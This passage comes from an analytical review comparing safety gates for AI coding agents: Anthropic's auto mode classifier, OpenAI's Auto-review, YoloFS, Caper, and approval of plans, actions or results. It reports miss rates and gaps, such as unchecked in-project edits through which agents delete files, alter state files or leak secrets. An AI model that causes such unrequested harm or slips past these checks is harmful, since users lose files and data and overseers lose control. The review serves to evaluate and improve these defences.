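Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads differ. Anthropic measured its false-positive rate on ordinary work, in which most actions are plainly acceptable. The stress test consists entirely of requests that leave it unclear how much the user has permitted, which is the judgement Anthropic had found hardest for its classifier.

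The exemption for project files also matters more in the stress test, where over a third of the actions were edits that the classifier never checked. In clean-up tasks, where auto mode had a miss rate of 92.9%, agents often could not use the expected command-line program and instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. Version control can restore such a file, but only after somebody notices the edit, and another program may have acted on it by then.

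Neither miss rate is a good estimate for a user whose instructions are sometimes ambiguous. If a tenth of the harmful actions in that user's sessions came from requests like those in the stress test, and auto mode missed 17% of the rest, it would miss about 23% overall. If half came from such requests, it would miss 49%.

A better classifier may not be enough to resolve this ambiguity. Wang and colleagues argue that some facts, such as which of several jobs the user meant, are missing from the request. They cite a study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask questions raised success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but asking them "Which of these three jobs?" uses their knowledge better than asking them to approve a command. Wang and colleagues also found no automatic intent checks in the 21 products they examined, which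 they take as evidence that such checks aren't ready. That finding fits poorly with auto mode, which was already judging users' intent by then.

### Harm in ordinary use

Anthropic's August analysis of flagged sessions found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

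This is the most direct evidence on whether auto mode prevents damage, but users chose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. Even if his checking prevented most accidents, the remaining ones would count against manual approval.

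Using only flagged sessions can also make equally dangerous modes look different. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 63 of them, all flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto-mode sessions might be flagged more often for minor reasons if they run longer. But longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

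Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or any adjustment for the type of work. It could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning new users a starting mode and counting serious harm per task in both groups, including in sessions that were not flagged.

The only evidence on friction in everyday use comes from company claims. Vorwerck says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal by auto mode, which the company takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But all of these refusals could be false alarms, because a gate with a 0.4% false-positive rate would wrongly refuse at least one action in 10% of sessions if they averaged about 26 checked actions.

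### Later versions and OpenAI's Auto-review

Since the stress test, Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier some of the facts it used to lack. By August, the classifier could see whether a project contained unsaved work before a Git command that might discard it, and whether a push was going to a public or private destination. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending the user's secrets to an outside service. The 89% detection rate in the experiment with 1,053 testers also dates from August, but the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, so the rate doesn't show how the newer version handles ambiguous cases.

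More people now depend on auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose current edition describes the software as of 12 November, says that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, including the Enterprise plans that used to start in Manual mode. Unattended sessions and a special configuration for health data still start in Manual mode.

OpenAI's Auto-review combines an AI reviewer with a sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of internal use, the reviewer refused only seven of 10,000 actions, so friction was very low, but the snapshot doesn't show how many harmful requests it approved. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the default setup the reviewer sees only requests to leave the workspace. An agent can therefore delete the user's source files inside the project without approval. Auto mode has the same gap when the agent uses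 its editing tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic's August post.

### File changes that the user can undo

Zhong and colleagues built the filesystem YoloFS after studying reports of agents damaging files. An agent can run commands freely in the project and work as if its changes had taken effect, but YoloFS keeps those changes separate from the user's real files until the user reviews and commits them.

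YoloFS saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks for approval before a command opens files in sensitive places, such as the user's home directory. The prompt names the file, so the request is easier to judge than a command that might open anything.

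On the 11 tasks with hidden side effects, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the agent detected and reversed the damage in eight, including one where a code style checker had deleted two source files. It accepted the damage in the other three. For example, it detected that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but treated this as normal. The originals were still recoverable because nobody had committed the changes.

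Zhong and colleagues count all 11 as successes because the user could still reject the changes. However, a program took the user's place, so the trial can't show whether people would have rejected them. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was much easier to spot than it would be among hundreds of changes at the end of a long session.

The researchers measured friction on 112 routine tasks, each consisting of one operation such as copying or deleting a file.

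| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code alone | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Prompts per task, all tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Prompts per task, inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prompts per task, outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

YoloFS removed prompts mainly inside the project, where the user can undo the changes. Codex matched it with a sandbox, but that sandbox doesn't hold project changes back for review. The program that answered the prompts always gave permission and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could. A user who approved one action at a time would see more prompts. The prompt count also leaves out the final review, which could become a habit like any other approval.

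### Judging commands by their effects

YoloFS depends on the agent or the user to recognise the damage. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which gives this job to a separate AI model. Caper first saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command there with the network off. It reports the effects to the model, including changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

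The researchers extended the YoloFS tasks to 102 dangerous ones and paired each with a safe version. Both versions had the same request, files and command, but in the safe version the command started a harmless program. The pairs measure protection and friction together, because a gate that blocks both versions hasn't detected the danger.

| Method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
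|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | – |
| Caper's model, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they show the same model with different evidence. Without the report, the model prevented much of the harm, but only by blocking too readily. With it, the model prevented more harm and hardly ever blocked a safe twin. A model that predicted the effects from the code did even better on harm, at 3.9%, but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The report of what had happened therefore removed nearly all the false alarms, which neither extra caution nor prediction had done.

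The result for YoloFS was similar to the earlier one, though with a different agent. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks (65%), compared with eight of 11 in the original trial. The comparison seems to omit YoloFS's last safeguard, the user's review before committing.

Caper also did best on 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER, where 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% without approval. But the share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, because it more often refused or stopped to ask the user. The delay was small. The model typically took about three seconds to decide, and the sandbox added half a second to each command it allowed.

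The developers tested their own system on a benchmark they partly designed, and each system attempted each task only once. Because the tests used a substitute classifier, the table doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. More fundamentally, Caper can restore files but can't recall an e-mail or undo a change to a remote database. It relies on keeping the network closed during the trial run, so it is hard to use for work that consists mainly of calls to outside services.

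### Approving plans, actions or results

These designs ask for approval at different points in a task. A user can approve the agent's plan, each action, or the result.

| What the user approves | Number of decisions | What the user can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Usually one per task | The intended approach | The agent may depart from it, or a step may have hidden effects |
| Action | Up to hundreds per session | The command before it runs | The command may not reveal its effects |
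| Result | One per session, or one per batch of changes | What actually changed | The user can't undo effects outside the held files |

One of Wu, Chen and colleagues' cases shows the advantage of approving results. The user asked an agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, which also overwrote a source file. A plan would probably have read "run the deployment tool", and a permission prompt would have displayed `./tool`, so a careful user could have approved both. The overwritten file, however, appeared in the list of changed files.

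Reviewing results after an agent acts is too late to prevent a password leak. On SABER, harm occurred in slightly more tasks with YoloFS than when the agent ran without approval (21.2% against 19.7%). Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to passwords being impossible to take back once sent. Sending such data needs a check beforehand that shows exactly what will be sent and to whom.

Plans are most useful for settling what the user wants. If she asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a plan that lists the branches lets her take the ones her colleagues still use off the list. Claude Code's users reject many plans, but once they have approved one, they may trust it too much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct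 if it passed its tests.

The second habit suggests that approving results is risky, because a test covers only what its author thought of. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed hidden defects in finished code. A reviewer can easily spot a deleted folder in a list of changes but could miss a subtle security flaw in an edited file. Caper's trial didn't test how well people would use such a list, because a model read every report. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same tasks and vary only whether they approved the plan, the actions or the results.
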